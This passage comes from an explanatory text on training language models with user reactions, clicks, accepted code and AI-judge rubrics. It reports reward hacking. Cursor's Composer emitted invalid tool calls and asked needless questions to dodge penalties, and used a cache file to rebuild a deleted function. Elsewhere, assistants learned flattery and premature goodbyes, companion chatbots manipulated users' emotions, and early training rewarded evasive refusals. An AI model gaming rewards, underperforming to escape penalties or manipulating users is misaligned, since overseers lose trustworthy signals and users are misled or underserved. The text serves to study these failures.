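| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
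| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The team counted seven successes in eight versions, which is correct for breadth and depth separately. But breadth fell slightly in version 8 and depth fell in version 12, so six versions improved on both. Four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both measures. The intervals for breadth and depth are more trustworthy than those for the Love reactions, because the team averaged each user's behaviour before comparing the groups.

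Some of the gains had little to do with feedback. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, equal to version 9's total gain. Most of version 10's gain came from letting the model decide when to send a picture. The best evidence for the training method comes from two tests that each changed one thing. Training on prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of older traffic raised depth by 10.6%, and replacing an online form of DPO with GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%.

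Fresh data also mattered for the preference model. A model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with raters 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches.

Version 12's win rate against the previous version, as measured by the preference model, was 70.7% on user prompts, the highest for any version, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had over-optimised the policy, moving it to replies that the preference model could not score reliably. They then capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, which limits how much the policy can change in one release.

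The ceiling does not separate good versions from bad ones very well. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. Version 11 came before the ceiling was set, but version 14 came after, although the team writes that all later versions kept to the limit. Version 12 stands out more clearly for the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points. The next largest gap, in version 14, was 11 points. A company copying this method would do better to watch the gap, though one failure in eight releases is too little evidence to set a threshold for either measure.

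### Four reasons not to optimise reactions directly

The preference model that misled the team on version 12 was trained on feedback from raters, so its failure is not by itself evidence against user signals. Nie and colleagues give four other reasons for keeping these signals out of reinforcement learning.

**Delayed feedback.** Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore scores long answers above questions. In the kettle case, the assistant asks for the order number in answer A, which would probably get no reaction, and promises the money at once in answer C, which might get a heart.

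Thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Training on these ratings rewards flattery, a fault that OpenAI had to correct in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.

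The mood of earlier turns affects a user's reaction to the latest reply. A reward model trained on these reactions therefore gives too much weight to that mood and too little to the quality of the reply.

The team publishes no figures for these biases, but the Love experiment is evidence for the first two, since its policy asked fewer questions and said more goodbyes. The other two would have inflated the Love model's 85% accuracy, because a model can separate many loved replies from unloved ones just by recognising a happy conversation or a popular topic.

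Correcting the reward model may not be enough. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, so they now also clean up the conversations it trains on.

*WildReward* (2026), however, describes reward models trained on real conversations, without rater comparisons, that matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests. They had at most 8 billion parameters, yet outperformed some models with 70 billion. But those tests measure how well a model ranks fixed answers, and the farewells appeared only once a policy was optimized to produce high-scoring answers.

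What users write is more informative than the buttons they tap. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models revised faulty answers from real conversations, with or without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, while the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. But the gains were similar in a second experiment with planted errors, where agreement was high. The researchers had first discarded about half of the complaints as matters of personal taste, such as a request for a vegan recipe from a user who had not previously mentioned wanting one.

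Fixing one answer is easier than training a model to avoid the mistake. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on answers revised in response to users' complaints, it improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Complaints may be most useful to the shop as a list of faults for its raters and guideline writers to examine.

### Engagement and benefit to the user

Both Meta projects showed that training can change how users react, but neither measured whether users were better off. For an entertainment product, users' reactions partly reflect whether they benefit, since people who come back to chat with a character presumably enjoy it. Return visits are harder to interpret when the user wants a task done. If the kettle's owner returns to the shop's assistant within six hours, the first answer most likely did not work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their six-hour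 signal cannot distinguish a user who returns because the assistant helped from one who returns because it didn't.

Continuing a conversation is just as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues found that later messages in a conversation often contain negative feedback but seldom praise. Many users who continue are rephrasing a request or correcting a mistake, but when a model is trained to predict continuation, each of these messages counts as a success.

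The choice of signal can push the same behaviour in opposite directions. Rewarding heart reactions taught Meta's assistant to say goodbye too soon, whereas a chatbot rewarded for time spent could learn to stop people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots answered a user's goodbye with messages designed to provoke guilt, curiosity or fear of missing out. These messages raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. An engagement metric would count all of the extra activity as a gain, even though much of it came from curiosity or anger and many of the replies were brief attempts to correct the chatbot.

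The strongest evidence on longer-term effects comes from randomised trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how relationship-seeking it was, including how much it joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. They did not find the warmer versions more helpful at any stage.

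Attachment lasted even as the appeal faded. People who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that one more person would do so for every 23 given a warmer version rather than a colder one. Because the study scheduled the conversations, it cannot show how often people would have returned by choice. It does suggest that a week-long A/B test, like Meta's, would evaluate a warm personality while much of its novelty remains.

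Evidence of outright harm is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time and found that heavier social use was associated with less time spent with other people, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The indirect association between social use and well-being was very small, about −0.02 on a standardised scale. The study was also observational, so people who already spent less time with others may have turned to chatbots more.

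Li and colleagues conclude that engagement does not measure welfare, and they use their predictor only to choose which candidate versions to A/B test. Releases then depend on the test results and human review. But the tests also measure engagement, over seven days, so the reviewers must notice if a version keeps people talking without helping them.

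## Clicks, accepted code and other business results as the reward

Some companies base the reward on what happens after someone uses an output, rather than on opinions or reactions. For example, a shopper clicks on an advertisement or scrolls past it, or a programmer keeps a suggested line of code or deletes it. Companies get these results from normal business at no extra cost, and the results are more closely tied to revenue than a heart reaction to a chat message. But they also depend on much more than the output. A kettle advertisement may get clicks because of the picture, the price or the people who see it, so a company that wants to train a model on clicks must first work out how much the text contributed.

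### Pairs of advertisements that differ only in their text

Jiang and colleagues used records of past Facebook advertisements to train AdLlama, Meta's model for rewriting advertisers' text. Many advertisers run several texts for the same advertisement, with the same picture, title and target audience. Any two of these texts form a preference pair, and the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) counts as preferred. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, which gave about 7 million pairs. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback, and describe each view as a small piece of human feedback, so that thousands of people "rate" every text.

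The team also tried a reward model that predicts the click-through rate of a single text, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. Property and restaurant advertisements attract clicks at very different rates regardless of their wording, and comparing texts in pairs cancels out that difference.

Even so, the reward model picked the better text only about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the shortfall comes from luck in the clicks. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and another 3.0%. After 2,000 views each, they should have about 66 and 60 clicks, but the weaker text will be ahead more than a quarter of the time. A perfect reward model would be marked wrong in those cases. The two texts in a pair may also have reached somewhat different people, because Meta's system tests the texts and favours those that do well.

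Alibaba's advertising team found the same noise with product titles on its shopping platform. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), models trained on pairs with at most 100 views ranked titles correctly 52.3% of the time, against 57.6% for models trained on pairs with more than 500 views. The team's first attempt used DPO on 50,000 pairs, and its titles beat the human-written ones in only 42.1% of comparisons. Each training pair matched a machine-written title with the human-written one it had beaten in a two-week test, and some of those wins were probably due to chance.

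To identify titles that had won by chance, Chen and colleagues showed the same titles to a second group of users under identical settings. A pair counted fully in training if the same title won in both groups, and half otherwise. They also gave more weight to larger gains and changed how the model generated candidate titles. The deployed version raised click-through by 1.11% over human-written titles, and advertising revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. A smaller business can easily use a second group too, since this requires only traffic, not extra labels.

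### AdLlama's objective and its ten-week test

Meta trained AdLlama to maximise the usual objective, less a penalty for length:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − α · length(y)

The last term subtracts α for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. If α is 0.01, a 40-token text with a reward of 1.2 scores 0.8 before the KL penalty, and a 90-token text with a reward of 1.5 scores 0.6, so training favours the shorter one.

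The penalties did not prevent over-optimisation. The reward kept rising, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small set of human comparisons to choose which saved version to release.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. After adjusting for the advertisers' past results, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.0296). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%. Before adjustment, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the other model, a 13% difference. AdLlama very probably raised the click-through rate, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

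Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their texts, an average of 19.9 each compared with 16.8, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But some of the extra clicks may have come from the larger number of variations, even if the average text was no better. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, and an advertisement with more variations is more likely to include a good one.

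The reward did not reflect which suggestions advertisers chose, so a text that would get many clicks earned a high score even if no advertiser would accept it. The team suggests weighting the reward by the chance that an advertiser picks the text.

Companies use clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are much rarer. Suppose one click in 50 leads to a sale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click-through from 3.1% to 3.3%, a company needs about 124,000 views of each version. To detect the same relative rise in sales, it needs about 6.4 million. But a text can raise clicks without raising sales, for example by hinting at a larger discount than the shop offers. Meta's team published no purchase results. Alibaba's revenue figure doesn't show whether purchases rose either, because if advertisers pay by the click, revenue rises with clicks whether or not anyone buys. Rewarding sales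 directly would avoid this problem, though a model trained to compete for sales can learn to deceive.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Meta trained AdLlama once, on old records. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on what its users did in the past few hours. (SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.)

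One of the editor's features, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how a reward can teach this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

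0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average and is worth showing, whereas one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code. The company set the threshold at 25% by deciding how much interruption a correct suggestion is worth, which it can't determine from user data alone.

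The method needs on-policy data, so each update makes the existing data stale. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users immediately and collects fresh responses, which takes one and a half to two hours per step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests did not change, programmers accepted about as many of Tab's suggestions as before and rejected fewer. For example, if they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790 and reject about 487, down from 700.

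### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the work is not, and live training avoids having to guess at that person's behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle as it worked in March 2026:

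1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records their responses, across billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's data systems turn these responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
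5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the version in training or one very close to it. Rewards from live use are noisy, and the team needs large batches to make any progress.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or any measure of uncertainty, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are. Those two measures are also indirect. A programmer may delete good code because the plan has changed, or leave bad code in place because nobody has read it, and a user who gives up on the tool sends no dissatisfied message.

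### Two ways to avoid a penalty

The team found two cases of reward hacking. Both arose because some behaviour escaped the penalty for failure.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose success scores +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing some task. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call is discarded and receives neither reward nor penalty. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, which makes invalid calls more likely. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

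The second was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a bad edit lowered the reward, but a clarifying question did not. On risky tasks, Composer learned to ask instead of editing. A good programmer also asks when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward function discouraged asking too many questions. The share of replies with edits fell steeply. Staff were monitoring that share, so they noticed the decline and changed the reward function until the share levelled off. They have not published the new formula.

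Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing earns zero. There it does what Cursor wants, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. Someone who has asked Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question has lost time. Whether a zero is safe depends on what doing nothing costs the user. (The Love reward at Meta pushed the other way and made the assistant ask too few questions.)

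Later Cursor reports describe more faults of this kind, mostly in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times used only the terminal, ignoring its other tools. Staff watched for such habits and added rewards to counter them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a model that had to rebuild a deleted function and found the function's signature in a leftover cache file. Cursor discovered this with AI monitoring tools. The announcement has no new results from the five-hour cycle. User data remain important to Cursor, which trained a newer model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens that include developers' interactions with their AI agents. Using such data raises questions of permission as well as quality.

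### A learned reward or the users' own behaviour

Meta trained a reward model on clicks and used it to score new texts. Cursor rewards its model based on what users actually did. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has tried both approaches in its recommendation system, OneRec-V2. The system represents each video as a short code and generates the code of the next video to show, much as a language model generates the next word.

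People spend longer on long videos whether or not they like them, so watch time, the simplest direct reward, needs adjusting for length. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's OneRec Team, compares each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. For example, watching fifty seconds of a one-minute clip ranks high for someone who usually leaves such clips after twenty. The top quarter of viewings in each batch get a reward of +1, any video the user marks as disliked gets −1, and training excludes the rest.

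The alternative was a reward model that combines several goals, including likes and comments. Kuaishou tested both, and a mixture, in A/B tests against its previous system. These are the results on its main app:

| Measure | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
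| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Direct feedback did slightly better on time spent, which Kuaishou considers its most important measure, and much worse on everything else in the table. The pattern was similar on Kuaishou Lite, the company's second app. Each system mostly improved what its reward measured. The experiment is weak evidence on whether a learned reward is generally better than a direct one, because the two rewards measured different things. A fair test would use a reward model that predicts watch time alone. The report also gives no margins of error, and the differences in time spent are only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

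A reward model can score any number of outputs that no user has seen, but this takes so much computing power that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users. Direct feedback needs no extra scoring but exists only for videos that the platform has already shown. It also works much better when the current system chose those videos. When the team trained OneRec only on videos that an older system had picked, comments fell by 5% and video views by 0.9%. When the team used about the same amount of data but included videos that OneRec had picked, comments rose by 6.4% and views by 0.7%. A company with little traffic would struggle to collect enough direct feedback on each new version, so the kitchenware shop would probably have to use a reward model.

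### When real users expose a reward hack

The OneRec Team argues that direct feedback avoids reward hacking because there is no reward model for the policy to exploit. That removes one source of error, but what the company measures can still differ from what it wants. For example, people do not value every video they watch to the end.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, since a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and counts the data. But they think it is also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, and each attempted hack in effect shows the company a flaw to fix.

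A user exposes a fault only if they notice it before the reward is final and the company's signal records their objection. For example, when Composer writes code that doesn't run, the user sees the error within minutes and complains or removes the code, so the model's reward falls.

The reward did not correct itself in either of Cursor's own two examples, and staff had to find the fault and change how the system counted the data. Users saw needless questions immediately, but the reward function did not penalize questions, so the users' annoyance did not reach the training algorithm. Staff detected the surplus questions from the share of replies with edits, which they tracked separately from the reward. The broken tool calls were visible in the logs, but Cursor's own rule discarded them.

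Users miss other faults altogether. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's accounts. The user tests it, is satisfied and keeps the code, so the edit counts as one that persisted. If someone discovers the hole six months later, the model will already have gone through hundreds of updates. By contrast, a shopper soon notices that an advertisement overstated a discount, but only after the click that earned the reward.

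A system can harm people whose behaviour the company doesn't measure. When OneRec-V2 handled every request in a test, views of cold-start videos, those with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou's main app and 36.7% on Lite. The makers of new videos lost much of their audience, but watch time didn't reflect this loss. Viewers had no reason to object, since they never saw the missing videos, and likes and comments rose strongly in the same test. The new system differed from the old in more than its reward, so the reward may not have caused the drop in views.

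Cursor's argument is therefore sound for visible faults that appear quickly and are recorded in the data. To catch other faults, a company needs measurements outside the reward, such as security reviews of a sample of accepted code, and people to examine the results.

### Late results and long tasks

Many of the results a business cares about most arrive late. The kitchenware shop would like to know whether a customer who got help with a kettle buys from it again within 30 days. If the shop updated its assistant every five hours, it would get the answer 144 versions later, when the assistant might no longer write replies like the one the customer received. The shop could update less often, which would make it slower to react to new problems, or it could reward something that happens sooner.

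Kuaishou chose to reward the earlier signal, watch time, because it correlates with time in the app and with how many days people use the app over the following week. In a one-week test of the deployed system, time in the app rose by 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on Lite, but the number of days people used the app over the following week rose by only 0.07% and 0.03%. The OneRec Team acknowledges that its rules only link short-term results to long-term ones, and plans to train on long-term value directly.

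Even when a result arrives quickly, it may be hard to tell which decision caused it, a difficulty that engineers call credit assignment. AdLlama largely avoids this problem because each output is one short text and is compared with another that has the same picture and audience. A support conversation, by contrast, might contain ten replies from the assistant. If the customer buys again, any of those replies may have been the reason, or the customer may simply have liked the product. An A/B test can show that one version of the assistant leads to more repeat purchases than another, but not which of its replies made the difference.

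Coding agents face this in an extreme form. Composer now gets feedback on most edits within about an hour, but Cursor expects agents to work alone for several hours. Feedback will come less often, though the team hopes it will be clearer because the user will judge a finished piece of work. A single attempt can already run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Composer 2 applied the final reward to every token of an attempt, including the summaries the model writes for itself when its memory fills up. After a successful attempt, the model is more likely to repeat useful summaries, but also mistakes that happened not to matter. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of correct calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

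For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the step where the mistake occurred. The training system goes back to that step and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose the right one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that step only. The reward for the whole attempt still applies.

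This requires a person or program to know which step was wrong. An error message makes that easy when a tool is missing, but a poor choice about how to organise code produces none, and may cause trouble only months later, when someone else tries to change it.

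## AI judges in place of human raters

Faults that produce no error message, such as a misleading refund reply, are found only when someone reads and assesses the work. Companies increasingly give this task to an AI judge, which can review thousands of answers overnight, before any customer sees them.

### From a written standard to a reward

The developer writes down what a good answer looks like, either as a few general principles or as a rubric with separate criteria. The judge then receives a prompt containing this standard, the customer's message, two candidate answers and an instruction to choose the better one.

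In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google had the AI judge write out its reasoning before comparing two answers. They then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word, which carry more information than the choice alone. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the team ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

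Suppose the judge compares answer A, which asks the kettle's owner for the order number, with the mistaken refusal B. It gives A an 85% chance of being better when A comes first and 65% when A comes second, so the average is 75%. If a judge always gave the first answer 80%, regardless of content, A's average would be 50%. Averaging the two orders would remove that judge's bias, but the result would not indicate which answer is better.

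The 75% becomes the label for the preference pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fits this label by scoring A about 1.1 points above B, and the rest of the training is the same as with human labels. Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a reward model trained on the same small judge's labels. This method requires running the judge throughout training, but there is no reward model to go out of date.

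### A rubric for the kettle reply

A rubric lets the judge score a single answer by checking one criterion at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, compute the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. They used a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. With those weights, the shop's rubric might look like this:

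| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the one-year rule for faulty goods | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for the order number | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a date for the refund | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Apologises for the trouble | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids promising money before finding the order | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | 3.9 in total | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Answer A scores (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9) / 3.9, or 0.74. The short answer D gets the same score because none of the criteria cover length. Most of B's 0.31 comes from not promising money, a criterion that an empty reply would also meet.

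Choosing the weights is a business decision. The current weights give a lower score to refusing a valid refund than to promising one without an order. If the shop raised the weight of the last criterion to 2, the refusal (B) would score 0.46 and the unchecked promise (C) 0.34, so training would favour the refusal.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids tuning weights by hand but makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

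### Constitutional AI and the comparison with human labels

Anthropic introduced training on AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests, but without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

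In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time following a randomly chosen principle. The team fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge picked the less harmful one, again following a randomly chosen principle. The team trained a reward model on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the data.

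Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison was not quite even, because Anthropic had changed its standard since collecting the human labels. Workers had originally just chosen the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the final comparison, they had instructions to prefer a reply that explained its refusal. AI feedback has an advantage here, because Anthropic could change its principles and generate new labels without hiring anyone, but the result doesn't show that the AI judge was better than people following the same instructions.

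Assistants could also over-optimise the judge's reward. Those trained for too long became harsh or told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for", or something similar, in most of their replies to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the team also got better results by restricting them to between 40% and 60%.

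Lee and colleagues made the direct comparison that was missing. They trained some policies on labels from a large Google model and others on human labels, and had people evaluate the results:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
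| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first three rows are consistent with chance, and people who compared the two kinds of policy directly liked them equally. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The tasks were fairly simple, such as summarising a Reddit post, and an ordinary reader, and apparently a model, can tell a good answer from a bad one.

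### Rubrics in training since 2025

Rubrics extended AI feedback to specialist work. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, with GRPO as the algorithm and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They then tested it on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. In one experiment they varied what the judge had to go on:

| Basis for the judge's score in training | HealthBench score |
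|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a rubric worked much better than asking it for an overall rating. A model could write the rubric about as well as people could if it had a good answer to work from. Rubrics written without such an answer were barely better than comparing each reply with a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues describe the difference as significant. A company's specialists may therefore be more useful writing good answers than writing rubrics.

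GPT-4o mini scored the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so part of the gain may have come from learning what this judge scores highly. This is less of a concern in a separate test on multiple-choice science questions, because a computer can check most of the answers without a judge. Models trained on science rubrics did up to 7% better on that test, in relative terms, than models trained on the judge's overall ratings.

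Generic criteria, such as whether an answer is concise, worked poorly because they missed what each question required. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reached a similar result for research reports.

 Its generator, which had learned from people's preferences between reports, produced better training rewards than general rubrics from people or rubrics from GPT-5.

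Judging has become very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The judge, a fast Google model, scored about 12,800 answers for about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. By comparison, OpenAI paid contractors about $200 for one expert answer. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts, then fell as training continued.

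Developers often combine a rubric with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives the rubric half the total weight and divides the rest among format, citations and use of the search tool. The judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4 instead of yes or no.

Some developers also use AI judges to train large models for everyday writing and conversation. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model rank its own answers. The model compared pairs of answers using general rubrics for the assistant's values, rubrics designed to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that staff had written for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first trained the model to judge using existing preference data, then kept updating its judgment using tasks with checkable answers. This assumes that getting better at judging code also helps a model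 judge an essay. The finished model ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard based on users' blind votes, though that result doesn't show how much the self-ranking contributed.

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek's V4 uses a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment instead of only producing a number. According to Kili Technology, a labelling vendor, this reduces the need for human labels but still requires data with rubrics. Anthropic has also kept developing its original method. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

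### Checking a judge against people

Before the shop trains on a judge's scores, it should have people label a set of answers that weren't used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. It can then compare how often the judge agrees with these people to how often they agree with each other. OpenAI did this for its GDPval grader, whose agreement with experts was within five percentage points of the experts' agreement with each other.

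An AI judge's rate of agreement with people can be fairly compared with people's agreement with one another only if both are measured on the same cases. Lee and colleagues' best judge matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, which they compared with 73–77% agreement between people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was confident, while the figure for people was for the original dataset. The judge would probably have done worse on pairs as difficult as those in that dataset.

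Overall agreement can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 replies and find 50 that promise a refund the customer is not entitled to. The judge's verdicts might be as follows:

| Staff verdict | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (950 replies) | 890 | 60 |
| Wrongly promises a refund (50 replies) | 40 | 10 |

The judge agrees with staff on 900 of 1,000 replies (90%), but a judge that approved everything would agree on 95%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is only about 0.12. The judge misses 40 of the 50 wrong promises (80%), and only one in seven of its rejections is correct. If each wrong promise costs $40, the missed ones would cost $1,600, and training a policy on the judge's verdicts would usually reward such promises.

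The shop should therefore report agreement separately for each type of case, because a single figure, such as the correlation for Airbnb's verifier, doesn't show how agreement differs between types. It also needs enough examples of the rare type. A random sample of 200 replies would contain about ten wrong promises. If the judge caught two of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

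Even a careful agreement test can't establish how useful a judge will be in training. Lee and colleagues tried two prompts for the judge. The reward model trained with the first prompt matched people's choices 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained with the second, but the second prompt led to the better policy. People should therefore also compare answers from the trained policy with those from the old one.

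### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is easy to measure because the test requires no human labels. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and their smallest in 56%. In those cases, the largest usually chose the first summary and the smallest the second. These models date from 2023, so the shop should measure the rate for its own judge. If the rate is high, averaging the results from both orders will leave most comparisons near 50%, and a cheap judge may be poor value.

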